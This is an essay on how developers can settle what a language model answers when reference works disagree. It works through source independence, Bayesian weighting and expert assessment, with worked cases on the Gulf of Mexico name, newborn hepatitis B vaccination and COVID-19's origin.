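Whatever rules apply, someone who finds two reference works in conflict still has to decide what the model should say, and can work through six steps to do so.

1. Classify the disagreement.
2. Trace each version to primary evidence.
3. Count the independent sources for each version.
4. Weigh the sources' expertise and their record of correcting mistakes.
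5. Choose the form of the answer.
6. Log the decision and set a date to review it.

No developer could do this for every fact, but it is worth doing for the contested facts that users ask about most and for any that could change a benchmark's ranking. A model with a search tool can also follow a shorter version while it answers.

### From classification to a logged answer

Reference works can disagree in at least six ways, which call for different answers.

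| Kind of disagreement | Example | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Grokipedia merges the journalist Bill Adair with a baseball manager | Give the correct version |
| Outdated fact | Grokipedia lists SpaceX's share sale as upcoming after it has happened | Give the newest version, with its date |
| Omission | Ruwiki's article on Kherson leaves out the Russian shelling | Include the missing fact |
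| Naming | Gulf of Mexico or Gulf of America | Use the name most readers will recognise and mention the other |
| Disputed evidence | The origin of COVID-19 | Describe the evidence, which way it leans and how strongly |
| Values | How much say parents should have over vaccination | Set out the positions without choosing one |

A single question can contain several of these, as the BorderLines question about Crimea does, and the grader should separate them before going further.

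People can sort disagreements fairly consistently. Mishra and colleagues use a scheme with five types. The seven reviewers who screened candidates for their benchmark agreed on the type about 95% of the time, and agreement on the training examples was 83%. Political disputes are probably harder to sort, because the two sides may not agree on what kind of dispute they are having. For example, a government that denies a massacre will call it a case of disputed evidence, while others call the denial an error.

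To trace a version, the grader follows its citations back to a record made by someone in a position to know, such as a court file or a laboratory's raw data. If the citations end at an encyclopedia or a page that cites nothing, that version has no evidence yet. Primary records can be wrong too, as Jimmy Wales's birth certificate may be, so the grader should ask how the person who made the record knew. If a good record settles the question, the grader can skip to the fifth step.

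Mishra and colleagues think a system that refuses to answer whenever sources disagree is no better than one that gives a confident wrong answer, because a narrower answer is often available. The model can usually say what all sides accept and where the dispute begins.

The log should contain the question, the type of disagreement, the evidence, the expected answer, the name of whoever decided, and what new evidence would change the decision. The review date depends on the subject. Many answers can go years without review, but American vaccine policy changes so often that *The State of US Vaccine Policy* (2026), a series from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, had 19 updates between 5 February and 29 October.

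### Why copies add nothing

In July 2008 Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old student from New York, edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a South American relative of the raccoon, to say that it was also known as a "Brazilian aardvark", a name he had made up. By the time Eric Randall told the story in the New Yorker in 2014, the name had appeared in the Independent, the Daily Mail and a book from the University of Chicago, and Wikipedia's article cited a 2010 piece in the Telegraph as evidence for it. This is circular sourcing, and a grader who counted publications would have found at least four in favour. An online search exposed the invention, because it found no use of the name before Breves's edit.

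The claim has since become a little truer, because some people now call the animal by that name. A name can become established if enough people copy it, but copying can't change when an event happened or how many people died in it.

A claim can also gain authority as it is copied. Grokipedia's first entry on DiResta accused her team at the Stanford Internet Observatory of censoring 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. By her account, the claim came from one online commentator, and a journalist then repeated it in written testimony to Congress. Grok added a mistake by linking her team to a separate complaint in the same testimony. Someone who counted the commentator, the testimony and Grokipedia would have three sources, one of them in the Congressional record. The primary document is the research project's final report, which gives roughly 22 million as the number of tweets the researchers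 collected for study. DiResta is a party to this dispute, but anyone can look up the report.

#### The arithmetic

Bayes' rule shows how much a second source is worth. In terms of odds,

odds after the evidence = odds before it × P(source supports the claim if it is true) ÷ P(source supports the claim if it is false).

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, so the odds are 1 to 1, and a source is right 90% of the time. If the source supports the claim, the odds become 1 × 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9 to 1, which is a probability of 90%. A second source that is just as accurate and reached the claim independently multiplies the odds by 9 again, raising them to 81 to 1, a probability of 98.8%.

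If the second source is a copy of the first, it will support the claim whether or not the claim is true. Both probabilities in the fraction are 1, so the odds stay at 9 to 1 and the probability at 90%, no matter how many copies there are.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) proved a more general result in *Experts*. Someone who follows another person's opinion only 80% or 40% of the time also adds nothing if they are just as likely to follow it when it is false as when it is true. He calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". A second source helps only if whoever produced it had some chance of noticing that the first was wrong.

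Many real sources are partly independent. In the table, the second source either copies the first without checking or does its own research, which is right 90% of the time.

| Chance that the second source copied | Probability that the claim is true if both support it |
|---|---|
| 0% | 98.8% |
| 50% | 94.0% |
| 80% | 91.5% |
| 100% | 90.0% |

The starting odds also matter. If a surprising accusation has a 10% chance of being true beforehand, one such source raises that to 50%, and a second, independent one raises it to 90%. This is a good reason to require a second source for claims that could damage someone's reputation.

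These figures are for yes-or-no claims. When many wrong answers are possible, two independent sources will rarely make the same mistake, so a shared mistake is strong evidence of copying. With ten equally likely answers and mistakes spread evenly among the wrong ones, if two independent sources that are each right 90% of the time agree, their answer is 99.9% likely to be correct.

Some sources that look independent share an origin. Yasseri (2025) reports in *Grokipedia* that Community Notes on X cite Wikipedia more than any other source except X itself. A note may therefore not be an independent check on Wikipedia, even though X shows it only when users who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful.

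### Choosing between experts

Sometimes the primary evidence is too technical for a grader to judge, and the specialists disagree about it. Goldman asked whether a layperson can have good reason to trust one expert over another while remaining a layperson. He identified five kinds of evidence that might help:

- the arguments that the experts make and how well they answer each other
- how many other experts agree with each of them
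- what qualified third parties think of them, including their credentials
- their interests and biases
- their past record of being right.

A layperson usually can't judge experts' arguments directly, because the premises require specialist knowledge. But they may notice that one expert answers every objection and the other never does. Goldman treats this as a modest sign that the first expert knows more. He warns against treating a quick, smooth reply as a sign of knowledge, since a skilled debater can give one without knowing the subject. That warning matters more now that any encyclopedia can use a language model to write fluent prose on subjects for which it has no evidence.

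Counting experts works only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman illustrates the problem with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. He argues that even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary biologists, a layperson would have no good reason to side with the creationists. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to him that we could assume independence until we have evidence against it. Goldman rejected this because people in the same field often learn from the same teachers and colleagues. The objection applies even more to language models, which train on much of the same text, so three chatbots that agree on a contested fact are unlikely to be three independent sources.

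A source's interests are easier to check. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports with non-profit sponsors and 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. This doesn't show which reports were wrong, and companies may have chosen to study their more promising drugs. But a gap that wide is a reason to look for independent research.

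Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. A layperson in 2000 couldn't tell whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. An astronomer who makes many such predictions correctly has shown expertise that laypeople can verify. A developer can judge reference works the same way, by keeping a list of disputed claims that later evidence settled and counting how often each work was right beforehand.

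#### Objections to Goldman

The most practical objection is that experts may be biased. Guerrero (2016), in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what we should do if all the experts may be biased, or if we don't know which ones are, and suggests that this is our usual situation. He is probably right about political disputes. One partial remedy, as with Ruwiki, is to give more weight to statements that go against the speaker's interests, but there may be none on the question at hand.

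In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi doubts that experts deserve much deference. He cites evidence that experts' judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more accurate than novices' and that both groups have much the same cognitive biases. This is a good reason to distrust a specialist's forecast about an election or a war, but a weaker reason to distrust a laboratory result that other laboratories have repeated, because that result doesn't rest on one person's judgment.

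*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) agrees that laypeople can't settle technical questions themselves, but doubts that assessing the experts reliably leads to a better-justified judgment in hard cases. Goldman himself called his conclusion a cause for "neither elation nor gloom". A grader can accept much of the paper's argument and still use Goldman's list, because "the experts disagree and we can't tell who is right" is an acceptable answer.

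A current language model is also not quite the layperson Goldman had in mind. It can read all the papers on both sides in minutes, and in some fields it can check the reasoning. But reading well doesn't replace missing evidence, and the model can't go back and test animals that were removed from a market six years ago.

### Three cases

Official bodies can disagree as much as encyclopedias do. In each of the following cases, a developer who followed "the official source" would first have had to choose one.

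#### The Gulf of Mexico

On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered that the Gulf of Mexico be renamed the "Gulf of America". According to the Congressional Research Service, the Secretary of the Interior told the US Board on Geographic Names on 7 February to make the change, and both federal registers of place names, one domestic and one foreign, now list the new name.

The order, as quoted by Wisconsin Geospatial News, renames the US continental shelf area. But according to *Gulf of America*, a discussion among OpenStreetMap's volunteer mapmakers, the domestic register's entry describes the whole gulf, including the Mexican and Cuban coasts, and keeps "Gulf of Mexico" as a variant. A contributor also points out that no UN body rules on individual names. The International Hydrographic Organization hasn't updated its list of seas since 1953, apparently because Japan and South Korea can't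 agree on what to call the sea between them.

This is a naming disagreement, so the primary evidence can show who uses which name but not which one is correct. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Google Maps shows the new name to users in the United States, the old one to users in Mexico, and the old name with the new one in brackets to everyone else. This is a reasonable compromise for a map label, which has little room. A chatbot that did the same would answer differently depending on where the user was, even though it has room for both names.

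The Associated Press uses the original name, Gulf of Mexico, and acknowledges the new one, Gulf of America, because its readers around the world have to recognise the place. That is a better rule for a model. Supporters of the change can object that it puts the official American name second, even for Americans. But the order's instructions on usage apply to federal agencies, and the model can tell users who write for an agency which name they need. If asked what the sea south of Louisiana is called, it could answer that it is the Gulf of Mexico, which the US government calls the Gulf of America.

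> It is the Gulf of Mexico. The US government has called it the Gulf of America since February 2025, so a document for a federal agency would use that name.

The answer gives only the month because the sources differ on the day. Michigan Public reports that Google followed the register's update on 10 February, while a March 2026 copy of Wikipedia's article *Gulf of Mexico naming controversy* dates the new entry to 18 February. The log should include a note to check general usage again in a year or two, since it could shift towards the new name.

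#### Vaccines for newborns

In 1993 the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the main professional body for American children's doctors, and the CDC pledged to keep a single vaccination schedule. In January 2026 the AAP declined to endorse the CDC's version for the first time, according to Drug Topics (2026). On 5 January the CDC had cut the number of diseases covered by its routine recommendations to 11, from 17 according to KFF's *The Court's Opening Shot on Federal Vaccine Policy Changes* or 18 according to other accounts. The AAP kept its recommendations for 18, and Becker's Hospital Review's *Pediatric group breaks with CDC's revised vaccine schedule* counted at least 28 state health departments that said they would follow the AAP's schedule.

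On 16 March a federal judge blocked the January cut, suspended the votes of the CDC's reconstituted advisory committee, and barred 13 of its members from serving. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reported in October that the government had appealed only the part about the members and that the committee had not met since the ruling. The CDC's older advice is therefore back in force while the case continues. A model that learned the January schedule and doesn't search will give parents outdated information.

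An executive order of 10 August called for major changes to the childhood schedule and could also mislead a model that reads only headlines. The Association of Health Care Journalists (2026) told reporters that the order can't legally change the schedule. Only the CDC's director can do that, after an open meeting of the committee.

The dispute about newborns concerns hepatitis B, a virus that attacks the liver. In late 2025 the committee replaced its advice to vaccinate every baby at birth with "shared decision-making", in which parents and a doctor decide case by case. Whether that was wise is partly a question of evidence. ABC News' *Changes to hepatitis B vaccine recommendations could leave millions of children vulnerable* describes a computer model of 3.6 million babies that compared the policies for babies whose mothers had tested negative. In the model, delaying the first dose until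 two months raised chronic infections over 20 years by 19%, and shared decision-making raised them by 83%. These estimates depend on assumptions about how many parents would still vaccinate. But about a third of newborns did miss the birth dose in the first half of 2026, according to *Decrease in hepatitis B newborn vaccination could lead to disease resurgence* (Levin-Scherz, 2026).

The government relied on an assessment of other countries' schedules, public trust and safety for the wider cut to the schedule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule*. The comparison with other countries has some basis, since some countries with little hepatitis B vaccinate later when the mother has tested negative. AJMC's *AAP Breaks With CDC, Maintains Broader 2026 Childhood and Adolescent Vaccine Schedule* (2026) objects that the government made the cut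 without new supporting data and ignored differences between the United States and other countries in how common the diseases are.

Goldman's list helps only partly here. The 28 states add little to the AAP's view if they simply adopted its schedule. Each side accuses the other of bias. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who chose the new committee, was an anti-vaccine activist, and he has criticised the AAP for taking money from vaccine makers. The judge found that the new committee was unbalanced and that some members were "distinctly unqualified", which bears on credentials, although judges are not medical experts. The best evidence is the vaccine's record. A Stanford paediatrician told ABC News that infant infections had fallen by a reported 99% since vaccination at birth began in 1991, though testing mothers during pregnancy must have contributed.

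The model shouldn't take a side on how much freedom parents should have, because that is a question of values. But a parent who asks whether a newborn needs the vaccine is mainly asking about the evidence, and the model should answer directly.

> Yes, according to the American Academy of Pediatrics and the CDC advice now in force, babies should get a first dose of hepatitis B vaccine soon after birth. The CDC's advisers dropped that advice in late 2025, but a court blocked the change in March 2026 and the case continues. About 90% of babies infected around birth develop a lifelong infection, which can lead to liver failure or cancer. Some countries start vaccinating later if the mother has tested negative. It's a good idea to talk to your doctor before the birth, especially if the mother has hepatitis B or hasn't been tested.

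This answer needs checking every week or two, and at once if the appeals court rules or the committee meets.

#### The origin of COVID-19

One explanation for the COVID-19 pandemic is that the virus passed from animals to people, probably at the Huanan seafood market in Wuhan. The other is that it escaped in a research accident, perhaps at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied related viruses.

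In April 2025 the White House replaced the government's COVID-19 information website with a page that presents a laboratory leak as the true origin. Two months later, an expert group at the World Health Organization concluded that the available evidence favoured an animal origin. It also said it could neither investigate nor rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not supplied the information it asked for. The US intelligence agencies had already split. The FBI favoured a laboratory origin with moderate confidence and the Energy Department with low confidence, while four agencies and the National Intelligence Council leaned towards natural exposure with low confidence. In January 2025 the CIA, previously undecided, favoured a research-related origin with low confidence.

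Much of the primary evidence is public. Worobey and colleagues reported in Science in 2022 that the earliest known cases clustered around the market, including those of people with no known link to it. Researchers later found genetic material from the virus and from raccoon dogs, which can catch it, in the same area of the market. But nobody has found an infected animal from the market, and this doesn't show whether animals or people left the virus there. Critics also argue that doctors looked harder for cases near the market, which would produce a cluster wherever the virus came from. The evidence for a laboratory accident is the coincidence of location and the missing records, but there is no known sample of the virus from before the outbreak.

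Counting opinions doesn't settle much about where COVID-19 came from. In a 2024 survey by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, 168 experts on average put the probability of a natural origin at 77% and of a research accident at 21%. They had mostly read the same papers, so their estimates aren't independent. U.S. intelligence agencies also share intelligence, and according to press reports the CIA changed its view without new evidence. A grader should therefore record that change as a reassessment of existing evidence.

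> Nobody has established how the pandemic began. The published scientific evidence leans towards a virus that passed from animals to people at or near a market in Wuhan, but no one has found an infected animal from there. A research accident is also possible, and the CIA, the FBI and the US Energy Department have judged it more likely, mostly with low confidence. Other US agencies have leaned towards a natural origin. China has not released records that could help settle the question.

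Each sentence of this answer can be checked separately, and both the White House and the World Health Organization could agree with most of them, though a user who believes either explanation may find the answer unsatisfying. A model with a search tool should look for newer assessments before answering, because part of the answer would be wrong if even one agency had changed its position.

### Four positions

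A developer could adopt a general rule instead of going through six steps. The three cases show where each of the four obvious rules fails.

| Rule | The gulf's name | Hepatitis B vaccine at birth | Origin of COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defer to one trusted work | Depends on the work | With the CDC, the answer changes twice in months | Depends on the work |
| Judge the primary evidence | Can't choose a name | Gives a clear answer | Leaves the question open, with a lean |
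| Present rival accounts side by side | Works well | Makes the evidence look more evenly divided than it is | Works if the model says how strong each case is |
| Let users choose their sources | Works well | Parents can pick the advice they already prefer | Two users can get opposite answers |

Deferring to a single reference work is easy and predictable. Most people treat an encyclopedia this way, and for uncontested facts it is sensible. The usual objection is that it entrenches incumbents. A model that always follows Wikipedia passes Wikipedia's errors on to people who will never open a rival work, and a better rival would have no way to show that it was better. A developer can reduce the problem by publishing conditions for trust, such as a maximum error rate in a blind test and a working correction process, and testing every candidate against them each year. Any work could then become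 the default or lose that status. The AAP's advice in January to ignore whatever the federal government said about vaccines had a similar weakness to blind deference, because it set no conditions for listening again. By late March, the AAP could accept much of the CDC's schedule.

Presenting rival accounts side by side works well for disputes about values and names. Sanger's proposal for Wikipedia would produce, in DiResta's example, separate "pro-life" and "pro-choice" entries on an abortion topic, and a model could summarise both fairly. With facts, though, anyone could exploit this approach by manufacturing a dispute. A government could cast doubt on a massacre just by publishing an encyclopedia that denies it. The developer should therefore require some evidence that originates outside a rival account before the model presents that account as a serious alternative. This will sometimes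 exclude a new claim that turns out to be right, so the log should record excluded claims for the developer to add when evidence appears.

Letting users choose has been tried in a crude form. DiResta spent a few hours with the AI search tool on Truth Social, Trump's social network, and found that it cited almost nothing but conservative outlets such as Fox and the Epoch Times. Yet when she asked whether someone had stolen the 2020 election, it answered no, because Fox had acknowledged this in the articles the tool relied on. This is mildly encouraging, since even a narrow set of sources can contain facts that hurt its own side. But that answer was accurate only because of what a few editors had published, and a user couldn't tell which other answers lacked such a check. Users should be free to ask what a particular source says, and the model should label the reply as that source's account.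 When they ask whether something happened, their preferences shouldn't affect the answer.

That leaves judging the primary evidence. This is the best rule for contested facts, but it also gives the developer the most power. Wikipedia's editors at least argue in public, whereas a model can settle a dispute in a second and give the result to millions of people. Yasseri describes an "illusion of consensus", in which an authoritative answer hides the disagreement behind it. Musk's plan to have Grok correct all human knowledge shows how extensively a developer might use this power.

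Developers already exercise much of this power when they choose training text and rank search results, so refusing to judge evidence wouldn't remove it. They can make their decisions easier to challenge by publishing the log for contested facts, with the evidence and reasons, and by letting outsiders submit contrary evidence and get a reply by a fixed date. A panel of people with different politics could review a sample of the decisions each quarter. Few users will read any of this, and a company can ignore its panel. Competition between developers helps only a little, because models trained on the same text may make the same mistake.

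For most questions, the developer can combine the rules. The model can defer to a well-tested reference work where nobody disputes the fact, and judge the evidence where reference works conflict. If the evidence is weak, or the dispute is about values, it can describe the rival positions. When it can't tell which of these applies, it should say what it checked and give the user the links.
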